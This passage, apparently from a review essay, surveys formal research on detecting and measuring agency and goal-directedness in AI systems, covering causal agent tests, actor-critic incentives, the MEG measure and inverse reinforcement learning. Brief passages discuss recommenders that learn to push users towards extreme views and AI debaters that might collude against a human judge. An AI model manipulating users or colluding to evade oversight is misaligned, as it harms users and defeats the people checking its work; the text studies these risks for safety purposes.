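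In the comments on Kenton and colleagues' online announcement, Kenton wrote that he expected coarse-graining to preserve the presence of agency, though it might change the number of agents and the labels, but that he had no results on this. The mouse that always leaves the middle square shows that some coarse-grainings remove agency, so a theorem would need a condition on what the broader variables preserve.

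### An actor and a critic

Many reinforcement learning programs have two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest estimate. Kenton and colleagues treat the estimate for the chosen action, Y, as the actor's utility. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward, so the critic does best when its estimates are accurate.

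Suppose such a program chooses between two roads for a delivery van, and its reward is 1 if the customer tips and 0 otherwise. Customers tip 80% of the time when the van is on time and 20% of the time when it is late. The van is on time on 30% of trips by the main road and 90% of trips by the side road. An accurate critic therefore estimates the expected reward as 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 for the main road and 0.74 for the side road, and the actor takes the side road. If roadworks then make the van on time on only 10% of side-road trips, the critic's estimate for that road falls to 0.26 and the actor switches to the main road.

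With the critic in the model, the test finds two agents. To check whether the actor responds directly to the traffic, the experimenter has to hold the critic's estimates fixed. With the estimates fixed at 0.38 and 0.74, the actor keeps taking the side road however bad the roadworks are. Only the critic responds directly to the traffic, while the actor responds to the critic. The actor and critic have different utilities, and no terminal edge connects them.

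A coarser model might contain only the choice of road, the arrival time and the tip. This model leaves out the critic, so the critic can't be held fixed, and the choice of road responds both to roadworks and to changes in how customers tip. The test finds one agent, whose utility is the tip.

Kenton and colleagues say that both models are accurate, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove it. If a road gets the van there on time with probability s, and customers tip with probability r₁ when it is on time and r₀ when it is late, the critic's estimate for that road is

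s r₁ + (1 − s) r₀.

The single agent in the coarse model maximises this same expected tip, so the two models predict the same choice of road after any change to the traffic or to customers' tipping.

The proof covers a single choice between two actions and assumes that the critic is always exactly right. On the first day of the roadworks, a critic that learns from experience still scores the side road at 0.74, so the actor takes it, although the one-agent model predicts the main road. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models describe behaviour only after learning has settled.

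### The incentive that went missing

In 2019, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used an actor-critic system to question whether causal diagrams reliably show what a program has an incentive to influence. The usual method relies on a theorem in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021). In a diagram with one decision, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the agent's utility.

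Christiano pointed to a plausible diagram in which the critic is the only agent and the actor is a mechanical part. The critic's estimates shape the actor's policy, but the diagram has no ordinary arrow from the estimates to the chosen road. The only chain from the critic's decision to its utility runs through Y and bypasses the arrival time and the tip. According to the theorem, the system then has no incentive to influence either one. But its response to the roadworks shows that the system does steer the van towards tips.

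The causal test reveals the mistake in this diagram. If an experimenter reverses the actor's utility, so that low estimates are good, the actor starts choosing the road with the lower estimate. The actor's choice is therefore a decision, and the diagram should show two agents.

This only partly answers Christiano. The theorem about incentives doesn't apply to a diagram with two agents, and Kenton and colleagues say that capturing the joint influence of the actor and critic would require developing a new criterion. The one-agent model does show the incentive, because a chain runs from the road to the arrival time to the tip. An analyst could therefore draw an accurate detailed model and still miss a danger that is obvious in the coarse one.

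### Partners with one goal

The actor and critic have different utilities but can be described as one agent. In an assistance game, a human and a robot share a utility but are clearly two agents. The human knows what she wants, and the robot has to work it out by watching her. Kenton and colleagues apply their method to a game in which the human and the robot each make two decisions. They believe Algorithm 1 produces the right graph, but Algorithm 2 assigns all four decisions to a single agent.

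When agents share a utility, the algorithm groups all their decisions as if they belonged to one agent. It groups decisions that are connected by terminal edges, and the rule for the shared utility has a terminal edge to every decision. The game violates the first assumption of Theorem 1, that terminal edges don't connect one agent's decisions and utilities to another's.

Kenton and colleagues suggest distinguishing one agent from several by looking for loops among the decision rules. Suppose a human points left or right to ask a robot for tea or coffee. The best way for her to point depends on how the robot interprets pointing, and the best interpretation depends on how she points. A single agent that remembers its earlier decisions and what it knew at the time has no such loop, because it can settle its last rule first and work backwards. But under this criterion, one forgetful person might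 count as two agents.

The same problem affects organisations. If a firm's employees care only about pay, and their pay consists entirely of a share of the firm's total profit, Algorithm 2 counts them as one agent. If the firm instead pays each department for its own results, the algorithm can count several agents, however closely the departments work together.

Jørgensen and colleagues give a reason not to treat two agents as one just because they share a goal. In their example, two agents each choose between two options and receive the same payoff. Suppose two coworkers choose between an old program and a new one, and can exchange files only if they choose the same one. Each gets 1 if both use the old program, 2 if both use the new one, and 0 otherwise. If each does what is best given the other's choice, they can get stuck with the old program, because switching alone would earn 0. A single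 agent choosing for both would always pick the new one, so the one-agent model isn't a valid abstraction of the pair.

The result changes if each colleague expects the other to respond in the best way to whatever they choose. Both then pick the new program, and the one-agent model is valid. This is enough when one joint choice is best, but if two are equally good, such as everyone driving on the left or everyone on the right, the partners also need a way to break the tie. On this approach, a team counts as one agent because of how its members coordinate, not just because they share a goal.

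Jørgensen and colleagues hope to apply this to groups of AI systems. In one proposed safety method, AI models debate each other to help a human judge find the truth, but the method may fail if the debaters collude. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that their theorem about fixed rules could help rule out collusion. However, the theorem applies only if the debaters' policies don't respond to changes in each other's policies, so it can't rule out collusion that develops while they train together.

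The first assumption can also fail in a way that makes the test miss an agent. Suppose a parent gives a child dessert on days when the child has tidied up. The dessert comes too late to affect that day's tidying, so no chain of ordinary arrows runs from the parent's decision to the tidy room the parent wants. The parent's policy works only because the child knows about it. Kenton and colleagues find that, in a case with this structure, Algorithm 2 labels the decision and utility of the agent in the parent's position as chance variables, so it would find the child but not the parent. It could likewise miss a manager who influences staff only through a bonus policy they know about.

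### Two recommenders with one diagram

Even when the number of agents is clear, the ordinary diagram may not show what they are trying to influence. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives the example of a recommender whose reward comes from predicted clicks.

Suppose moderate users click on 30% of mild posts and 10% of extreme ones. A run of extreme posts turns 40% of these users into extremists, who click on 90% of extreme posts. If engineers train the predictor on records of moderate users who saw such a run, it predicts that moderate users will click on 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42% of extreme posts. The program therefore recommends extreme posts. If users' opinions never changed, the predicted rate would be 10% and the program would recommend mild posts, so its policy depends on how easily people change their minds.

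Engineers could instead predict clicks as if users' opinions stayed the same. The program would then recommend mild posts no matter how easily people could be persuaded. Because both systems have the same ordinary diagram, Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust this kind of analysis only if no rules except those for decisions respond to other rules. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) also applies these diagrams to recommenders and treats them as able to show the "categorical absence" of an instrumental goal, a conclusion that requires the same condition.

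*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a general way to build the safer kind of system. Engineers calculate the reward as if users' opinions had developed under some default action, such as recommending mild posts. The program then can't increase its reward by changing opinions, though it may still change them as a side effect. Except for effects one step ahead, experiments alone can't determine the reward, so engineers also have to make assumptions about how opinions develop.

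This method also shows that a program can respond to how persuadable people are without trying to steer them. Suppose mild posts started turning 40% of moderate users into extremists. The calculated reward for extreme posts would rise to 0.42, and the program would start recommending them. Its policy would respond to the change in how opinions develop, but only to suit the opinions people would have had anyway. An arrow from the rule for opinions to the program's policy is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't by itself prove that the program is trying to change anyone's mind.

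### How far does the advice narrow the choice?

Kenton and colleagues offer some advice on choosing variables:

- Variables should represent things the modeller cares about, either as ways for an agent to exert influence or as things valuable in themselves.
- It should be clear how to measure and set each variable and its rule.
- The values of a variable should cover every possibility without overlapping.
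- No value of one variable should rule out a value of another.

They also tell modellers to make clear which variables are rules, and to distinguish a utility from what is only a means to it.

This advice excludes some bad models, such as one with separate variables for the temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. But all three models of the thermometer and both models of the delivery program can satisfy it. The first piece of advice depends on what the modeller cares about, so people with different concerns will choose different variables.

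The last piece of advice causes a problem for games that one player wins and the other loses. In chess, one player's win rules out the other's, so the model shouldn't have a separate variable for each player's win. But if both players' policies respond to a single variable for the result, Algorithm 2 treats the two opponents as one agent. Separate variables for their prize money would avoid this, because an organiser can set each prize independently. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid the problem by treating a utility as a function of the variables instead of as a variable itself. In their example, one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible, but the model needs only one variable for the number of bicycles.

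Kenton and colleagues consider the level of coarse-graining particularly important but give no rule for choosing it. Jørgensen and colleagues provide a way to check a proposed coarse model against a detailed one, which excludes many arbitrary groupings. They leave a general theorem about when a group forms a collective agent to future work.

Passing such a check may not be enough either. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) shows that a standard kind of abstraction can turn a model that correctly predicts the effects of interventions into one that doesn't. It argues that modellers also have to specify which real actions count as which interventions. In the delivery example, someone could make the van late by sending it along a slow road or parking it outside the customer's house for an hour. Customers might tip differently in the two cases, so "make the van late"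 has no definite effect on tips until the modeller specifies how it is done.

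## How can goal-directedness be given a number?

The causal test sorts systems into agents and non-agents, but agency seems to come in degrees. Levine places a thermostat, a chess engine and a human on a rising scale and asks what increases along it. Researchers already track an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with about a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On a set of software tasks, this horizon rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours in May 2026. AI systems can therefore finish much longer tasks than before, but measuring this doesn't require defining a goal.

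Other measures start from Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This works well for animals but badly for planets. If the stance is justified when it helps with prediction, then how much it helps might measure goal-directedness.

### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of explaining a system's behaviour. One treats the system as a device, which follows a mechanical rule from inputs to outputs. The other treats it as an agent, which has a goal and usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. An observer who starts with no preference between them can use Bayes' theorem to find the probability that the system is an agent:

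P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all the agent explanations that the observer considers, and D is the same average over the device explanations.

Newton's laws directly predict the parabola of a falling stone, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows that path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near 20 °C" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can pick good moves without searching ahead, so it reacts to the board as mechanically as a thermostat reacts to the temperature. But a mechanical description would be a huge list of numerical weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Orseau and colleagues therefore think there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance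 toward it, whereas under the causal test a Go program that has stopped learning generally doesn't count as an agent.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. There are four agent explanations, one for each balloon. In each, the triangle takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the observer averages over every ε from 0 to 1. In the device explanations, the triangle reacts only to its last move and to what is in the next cell. That makes 24 possible contexts with four moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ deterministic rules, or about 280 trillion. They also allow devices to deviate from their rules occasionally.

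In a simple case, the triangle is already moving right and crosses 20 empty squares straight towards the red balloon, with the other balloons behind it. The context never changes, so the device explanations give these moves an average probability of 6/(21 × 22 × 23), or 1/1,771. The agent explanations give them 1/4 × 1/21, or 1/84, where 1/4 is the initial probability of the red balloon and 1/21 comes from averaging over ε. The odds that the triangle is an agent are therefore about 21 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

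The experiments used more complicated paths. The scores below are negative logarithms of the average probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation. A gap of g between two scores means odds of e^g to 1 in favor of the explanation with the lower score.

| Behaviour | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
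| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Changes its target midway, if agents may change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| The same path, if agents may not change goals | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

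The odds in favour of an agent are about 940 to 1 for the direct path to the magenta balloon and about 98,000 to 1 for the roundabout path to the blue balloon. The odds are higher for the blue balloon, even though the triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed, because that balloon is so hard to reach without aiming for it.

The triangle that changes its target is the most relevant case for frame-dependence. Its path is the same in both rows, but whether it looks like an agent depends on whether the observer assumes that an agent can change its goal.

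The method has to choose between its two explanations even when both are poor. For example, it gives the random path a 92% probability of coming from a device, but assigning probability 1/4 to each of the 100 moves would score 138.6, which is better than either explanation.

Orseau and colleagues discuss widening the class of devices to include every computer program, with shorter programs given more weight. This makes agents hard to detect, because one such program is a planner that works out the best actions for any goal it receives. An observer can then redescribe any agent as a device by adding a description of the planner, which has a fixed length. Penalising slow programs reduces this problem, but everything may then start to look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't count the time that agent explanations spend planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by giving complicated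 goals less weight. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge and computing power.

The arithmetic shows both problems that Kenton and colleagues raised for this method, tiny choices and accidental success. If the triangle makes a single choice between left and right, with a balloon on each side, both explanations give that choice a probability of 1/2 and the observer learns nothing. A ball rolling along a groove towards the red balloon would succeed by accident, but it would make the same 20 moves as the triangle and get the same 95%. Watching for longer makes the mistake worse, and after 200 squares the calculated odds that the ball is an agent are about 1,700 to 1.

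### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) examine a system's internal states rather than comparing predictions. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the state of the world directly. Biehl and Virgo ask whether an observer can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about that hidden state, and its outputs as the best actions given those beliefs. The interpretation is consistent only if, whenever an input changes the machine's state, the corresponding belief changes exactly according to Bayes' theorem.

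In their example, a machine stores a number between 0 and 1, which an observer reads as the probability that some hidden condition holds. When the machine takes one of its two actions, the condition holds at the next step with probability 0.5 if it holds now and 0.4 if it doesn't. The machine then receives signal 1 with probability 0.9 if the condition holds and 0.4 otherwise. If the machine stores 0.5, the condition will hold at the next step with probability 0.45, and signal 1 should raise this to

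0.45 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648.

The machine's update rule correctly changes 0.5 to 0.648 when it receives signal 1 and to 0.12 when it receives signal 2.

The machine can pass this test even if its beliefs are false, because the test doesn't compare them with the machine's surroundings. But a machine that rounded 0.648 to 0.65 would fail under this reading, so the definition excludes systems that reason only approximately. The test also gives a yes or no rather than a number.

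In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) use a simpler notion of belief, which only rules possibilities in or out. They prove that an observer can attribute such beliefs to any system that keeps itself or its surroundings within an acceptable range. The beliefs may be trivial. If a heater that never switches off happens to keep a house between 19 and 25 °C, an observer can attribute to it the permanent belief that the house is somewhere in that range. The observer also chooses the range, and with it the system's goal, although Virgo and colleagues insist that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) continues this research but interprets only a system's outward behaviour, not its internal states.

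### The most random way to be that good

MacDermott and colleagues also use prediction, but they compare how well a goal predicts behaviour against random guessing instead of a mechanical rule. They introduce their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right with equal probability. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The hypothesis is that it wants the cheese, with a utility of +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it.

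A goal doesn't predict behaviour by itself, because two mice can want the same thing and differ in skill. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of average utility that some policy could reach. For each level, they take the most random policy that reaches it. They measure randomness by entropy, which for a choice between two options runs from 0 when the choice is certain to log 2, or 0.69, when it is a coin toss. (All the logarithms are natural.)

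Choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything beyond the goal and the level of skill. A mouse could get the cheese 80% of the time by always going right when the cheese is on the right and going left 60% of the time when it is on the left. But wanting cheese doesn't explain this mouse's bias towards the right. The most random policy with the same success rate is to go towards the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side it is on.

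The next step is to find which of these policies best predicts what the system actually does, and to subtract the score of uniform guessing:

MEG_U(π) = max_μ E_π [ Σ_D ( log μ(D | pa_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ].

Here is what each part means:

- π is the system's actual policy, and U is the utility function that the observer is testing.
- μ is one of the most random policies, and the maximum picks the one that predicts best.
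- E_π is an average over the situations and actions that arise when the system follows π.
- The sum runs over the system's decisions, D.
- log μ(D | pa_D) is the logarithm of the probability that μ gave to the action the system took, given what the system had observed.
- log(1/n_D) is the same quantity for someone who guesses uniformly among the n_D available actions.

When there is only one decision, the most random policies all have the form

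μ(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β E[U | d′, s]),

where s is what the system observes and d is an action. The number β measures competence. At β = 0 the policy is a uniform guess, and as β grows it settles on the best action. A negative β favours bad actions.

For the mouse, the probability of going towards the cheese is e^β/(e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β = log 2. This policy's average score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Uniform guessing scores log(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. The mouse with the habit of going right also has an MEG of 0.19, because MEG counts only regularities that can be predicted from the goal.

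These numbers measure how strongly each observation supports the view that the mouse is following the goal-directed policy rather than guessing. Each observation of the 80% mouse multiplies the odds in favor of that view by e^0.19, or 1.21, on average. For the perfect mouse, the odds double every time.

When a system makes several decisions in a row, the best action now depends on how well it will act later, so the most random policies are harder to compute. MacDermott and colleagues adapt an existing algorithm that calculates them backwards from the last step. They prove that in a Markov decision process there is exactly one such policy for each attainable average utility, and that β again identifies it. The best predictor has the same average utility as the real system, so the algorithm raises β when the model's average utility is too low and lowers β when it is too high.

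Adjusting β also keeps the score from depending on the units used to measure utility. A standard method for inferring goals from behaviour uses the same formula with β fixed at 1. Under that method, the perfect mouse's predictive score is −0.13 when getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. If those values are doubled to 2 and −2, the score rises to −0.018, so the mouse appears more goal-directed even though only the units have changed. MEG avoids this because the best β changes with the units.

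### Scoring the faulty lever

MEG can measure how much the choice of boundary matters when a program always chooses the left lever but a faulty motor pulls the wrong one 10% of the time.

If the motor belongs to the environment, the program's decision is which lever to choose. It always picks the one with the higher expected reward, so it gets the maximum score of 0.69. If the motor belongs to the agent, the decision is which lever moves, and the left one moves only 90% of the time. The score is then

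0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1 + log 2 = 0.37.

The score has fallen by nearly half, to 0.37, although the physical events and the average reward are the same. It is also 0.37 if the slip is part of the state and the agent knows about it in advance, because the program then makes the right choice only 90% of the time.

A worse motor widens the difference. If the motor slips 49% of the time, choosing left has an expected reward of 0.51, against 0.49 for choosing right. The program still scores 0.69 with the motor outside the boundary, but only about 0.0002 with it inside. If the motor slips 50% of the time, both scores are zero. MEG therefore depends on how reliably the program picks the better option, not on how much better that option is, and the boundary determines whether the pick is the program's command or the motor's movement.

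This is stronger evidence for frame-dependence than the change in optimal values, because the quantity that changes is itself a measure of goal-directedness. It still doesn't show that the program is an agent under one boundary but not the other, because both scores are positive for any slip rate other than 50%, and MacDermott and colleagues set no threshold above which a system counts as an agent.

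### What the propositions guarantee

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of MEG. Proposition 3.1 shows that multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged.

The multiplier can be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. This is reasonable because such consistent failure is no more likely to happen by accident than consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving negative scores to systems that do worse than chance, but leave it out for simplicity.

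According to Proposition 3.2, the score lies between zero and the sum of log n_D over all decisions. A system that acts uniformly at random scores zero, and one that follows the only optimal policy, or the only worst one, scores the maximum.

If two of four options are tied for best and a system always picks the same one, its MEG score is log 4 − log 2 = 0.69 instead of the maximum of 1.39, because the goal doesn't explain why it picks that one over the other. If all four are equally good, the score is zero. MEG can therefore be used even with empty goals that every system satisfies, because they score zero.

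The upper limit grows with the size of the problem. Ten decisions with four options each allow a score of up to 13.9, so a mediocre player of a long game can outscore a perfect player of a short one. This makes sense for a measure of evidence, since a long game gives an observer more evidence. But comparing two systems' scores reveals little about which is more goal-directed unless they face the same problem.

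A system has zero MEG for any goal it can't affect (Proposition 3.3). A mouse that goes left on rainy days and right on dry ones isn't aiming at the weather, even though its movements depend on it. Every policy leads to the same weather, so the most random policy with that result is uniform guessing. MEG measures how much better that policy predicts the mouse's movements than uniform guessing does, so it is zero here.

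### When nobody knows the goal

An observer often suspects what a system is trying to influence but doesn't have an exact utility function. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that might be trying to change its users' preferences in some unknown direction. In such cases, they let the observer name a set of target variables and take the highest MEG score across all utility functions of those variables.

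If the target variable records only whether the mouse got the cheese, there are three functions to try, apart from changes of scale, representing wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it, and not caring.

If a system follows instructions, the target has to include the instruction. Imagine a mouse trained to fetch the cheese when it hears one tone and stay away when it hears another. The two tones are equally common, and the mouse always obeys. If the target is only whether the mouse gets the cheese, it scores zero, because it gets the cheese half the time. When the target also includes the tone, a utility function can reward the mouse for obeying, and the score is 0.69.

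Theorem 4.1 concerns the things a system influences on the way to its goal. Let T be the final target and S the variables through which the system's decisions affect it. If knowing S makes the decisions irrelevant to predicting T, then

MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D).

The system looks at least as goal-directed towards the means as towards the end. MacDermott and colleagues call such means pseudo-terminal goals.

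The proof converts any utility function over the end into one over the means. Suppose the delivery van's customers tip 80% of the time if it is on time and 20% if it is late. An observer can then give "on time" a utility of 0.8 and "late" a utility of 0.2. Every way of driving has the same expected utility as it did when the utility depended on tips, so any behavior predicted by a desire for tips is also predicted by a desire to be punctual. The general formula is U_S(s) = Σ_t P(t | s) U_T(t).

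This helps anyone monitoring a system, because they don't have to wait for its distant effects. If the system is pursuing an outcome next week, and its actions affect that outcome only through the state of the world tomorrow, then tomorrow's state already contains the evidence. But it also means that MEG can't always tell a means from an end. The causal test can do this by cutting the link between them, as with the mouse on the ice.

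The condition about prediction is necessary. Knowing where the mouse that sees the cheese and always gets it ends up doesn't make its choice irrelevant, because the cheese's location affects both the choice and the result. The score is 0.69 if the target is the cheese, but zero if the target is only the mouse's position, since the mouse goes left and right equally often.

### Walking along a cliff

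MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. The agent earns 10 points on a goal square, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it an extra square upward.

They calculated each score twice, once using the actual reward function and once treating the goal as unknown. For the second calculation, they trained a small neural network to find the utility function over the squares that best predicted the agent's behaviour.

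The first experiment used policies that act at random a set share of the time, from 10% to 90%, and otherwise choose the best action.

| Share of random actions | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEG, known reward | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| MEG, unknown goal | 26.1 | 17.4 | 11.0 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

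Both scores fall towards zero as the agent becomes more random, apart from a tiny rise at the end of the first row. More strikingly, an agent that takes the best action nine times out of ten scores only 2.4 for the reward it is pursuing, but 26.1 for the utility function the network found.

MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss this gap, but the cliff probably explains much of it. The best predictor must have the same average reward as the agent. An agent that sometimes acts at random near a cliff will sometimes step onto it and lose 10 points, which lowers its average. A policy can match that low average while being quite random, so it predicts the agent's mostly careful route badly. The network can avoid this problem by finding a utility function that penalizes the cliff less. If this is right, a low score for a known goal may mean only that the system makes mistakes with large penalties.

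The second experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three or four.

| Goal squares | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEG, known reward | 37.8 | 21.4 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| MEG, unknown goal | 34.3 | 32.1 | 33.6 | 35.4 |

The known-reward score mostly falls as the goal gets bigger, because more policies do well at an easy task and success is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. The exception is that four goal squares score slightly higher than three. The unknown-goal score stays high throughout. Even with four goal squares, the best policy heads for the nearest ones, as if the agent wanted only those. That narrower goal is harder to reach by chance, and it predicts the agent's behavior better than the actual reward does.

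The one-square column also shows a weakness of the search. The unknown-goal score is 34.3, lower than the known-reward score of 37.8. It should be at least as high if the network can represent the real reward, because that reward is then one of the functions the search could find. But training can stop at a utility function that is good but not the best, so the algorithm guarantees only a lower bound on the true score.

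These small experiments ran on a laptop, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be impractical for large problems. It also requires running other policies in the system's environment, so recordings of the system's behaviour aren't enough. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) propose a measure they consider simpler and easier to compute. They ask whether a policy is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give a reward in only a few situations. They test the idea on toy decision problems.

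### What a high or low score leaves open

The most serious limitation MacDermott and colleagues describe is that the score depends on the choice of variables. If the target includes a system's own actions, and the observer allows any utility function, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. A music box that plays a tune of eight notes, each chosen from twelve, scores 8 log 12, or about 19.9, for the goal of playing that tune. For the same reason, they say it wouldn't be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. Their solution is to leave the actions out of the target and include only the actions' effects. Another option would be to penalise complicated utility functions.

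The opposite mistake is to leave out what the system is aiming at. A recommender that skilfully steers its users' political views could get a low score if the observer measures only how long they stay on the site. Recording a variable in more or less detail can also change the score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as a measure of the evidence of goal-directedness in a set of variables, and note that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goals.

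This makes the variables part of the reference frame for MEG, as they are for the causal test. But MEG needs no labels for rules, and it needs no variable for the system's utility because the observer adds the utility to the graph as a hypothesis.

MEG also has no equivalent of Orseau and colleagues' device explanation. A triangle that runs clockwise around a block of four squares is easy to describe mechanically, and their method would soon classify it as a device. With MEG, an observer can suppose that the triangle values those four squares equally and all others less. Two of its four possible moves keep it inside the block, so this goal predicts each step with probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 by chance. The triangle therefore scores at least 0.69 per step, half the maximum. A high MEG shows that a goal predicts the system better than chance does, but a simple rule might predict it better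 still.

Finally, the score depends on the situations the system encounters. Two mice might follow the same policy everywhere in a maze except at the entrance, where one turns left and the other right. In the left wing, both would take the correct turn at each of ten forks, and in the right wing, both would wander at random. The ten forks can add 6.9 to the score of the mouse that turns left and nothing to the score of the other. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores in this way.

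MacDermott and colleagues also suggest calculating MEG under interventions, in the spirit of the causal test, but leave this to future work. This should distinguish goals the system really has, which keep predicting its behaviour when circumstances change, from goals that fit only by coincidence. The ball in the groove would fail this test as soon as someone moved the balloon. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that any such score indicates only how well a formal model fits the system.

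## Can a system's goal be read off its behaviour or its internal states?

MEG needs an observer to propose a goal, or at least a class of possible goals. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from a system's behaviour and environment and tries to recover the reward the system is maximising. This is difficult because, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), many different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. For example, any behaviour is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere.

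Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin. This is a sensible way to pick an answer, and it excludes the zero reward, but it provides no evidence that the chosen reward is the system's goal.

### Changing the maze

Watching the same agent in different environments can provide more evidence about its goal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of an agent that always takes a shortest path to square x and stays there. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y is mildly rewarding too and the agent passes through it whenever doing so makes the path no longer. Watching the agent in a maze with different walls can reveal whether y is rewarding too.

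The agent's choice in another maze can put a bound on the relative value of x and y. Suppose x is 11 steps away and y is 4 steps away, and the agent goes to y and stays there. If a reward loses 20% of its value with each step of delay, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, as much as x, because the rewards from x would have started seven steps later.

Behaviour always leaves some ambiguity about an agent's rewards. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four squares lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the two sets differ only in scale and zero point. A reward of zero everywhere can't be ruled out either, since an agent that doesn't care what happens could by chance behave exactly like one that does. Amin and Singh set these cases aside and prove that an experimenter who can design any environment can quickly remove the remaining ambiguity.

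Their procedure pairs up the squares and lets the agent either stay on one or cross to the other. With 16 squares, four rounds of this find the best square and four more find the worst. For each remaining square, the agent then chooses between staying there for good and a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst square with probability α, and otherwise to the best. If the agent is indifferent when α = 0.3, the square's reward is 70% of the way from the worst to the best. The experimenter can test all the squares at once, and each round halves the range of α in which a square's indifference point could lie, so seven more rounds determine every reward to within 1% of the full range.

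This only works if the agent behaves optimally in every environment and its reward never changes. The experimenter must also be able to see its whole policy and to alter what every action does. Amin and Singh consider such control unrealistic, so they also simulate an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10 by 10 grid, where rewards range from 0 to 10. Even for the best method that used a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated reward averaged more than 5.

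An imperfect agent can sometimes reveal more about its goal than a perfect one. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch resolve the ambiguity for agents that randomise their choices in a particular way, known as entropy regularisation. If a mouse always goes left, we learn only that it prefers left. If it goes left 80% of the time and its choices follow a known formula, we can also work out how strong the preference is.

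### Wanting cheese, or hating it and planning badly

People often make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer both what a person wants and how the person turns wants into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls the second part a planner, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The paper shows that any reward is compatible with any policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns that policy. Observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, since the planner can be defined to match the behaviour in all of them.

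It might seem reasonable to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. For a mouse that always runs to the cheese, three very simple explanations are:

- The mouse gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever it in fact does and 0 for anything else, and it picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
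- It gets −1 for doing what it does and 0 for anything else, and it picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- It gets no reward for anything, and its planner returns its actual policy regardless.

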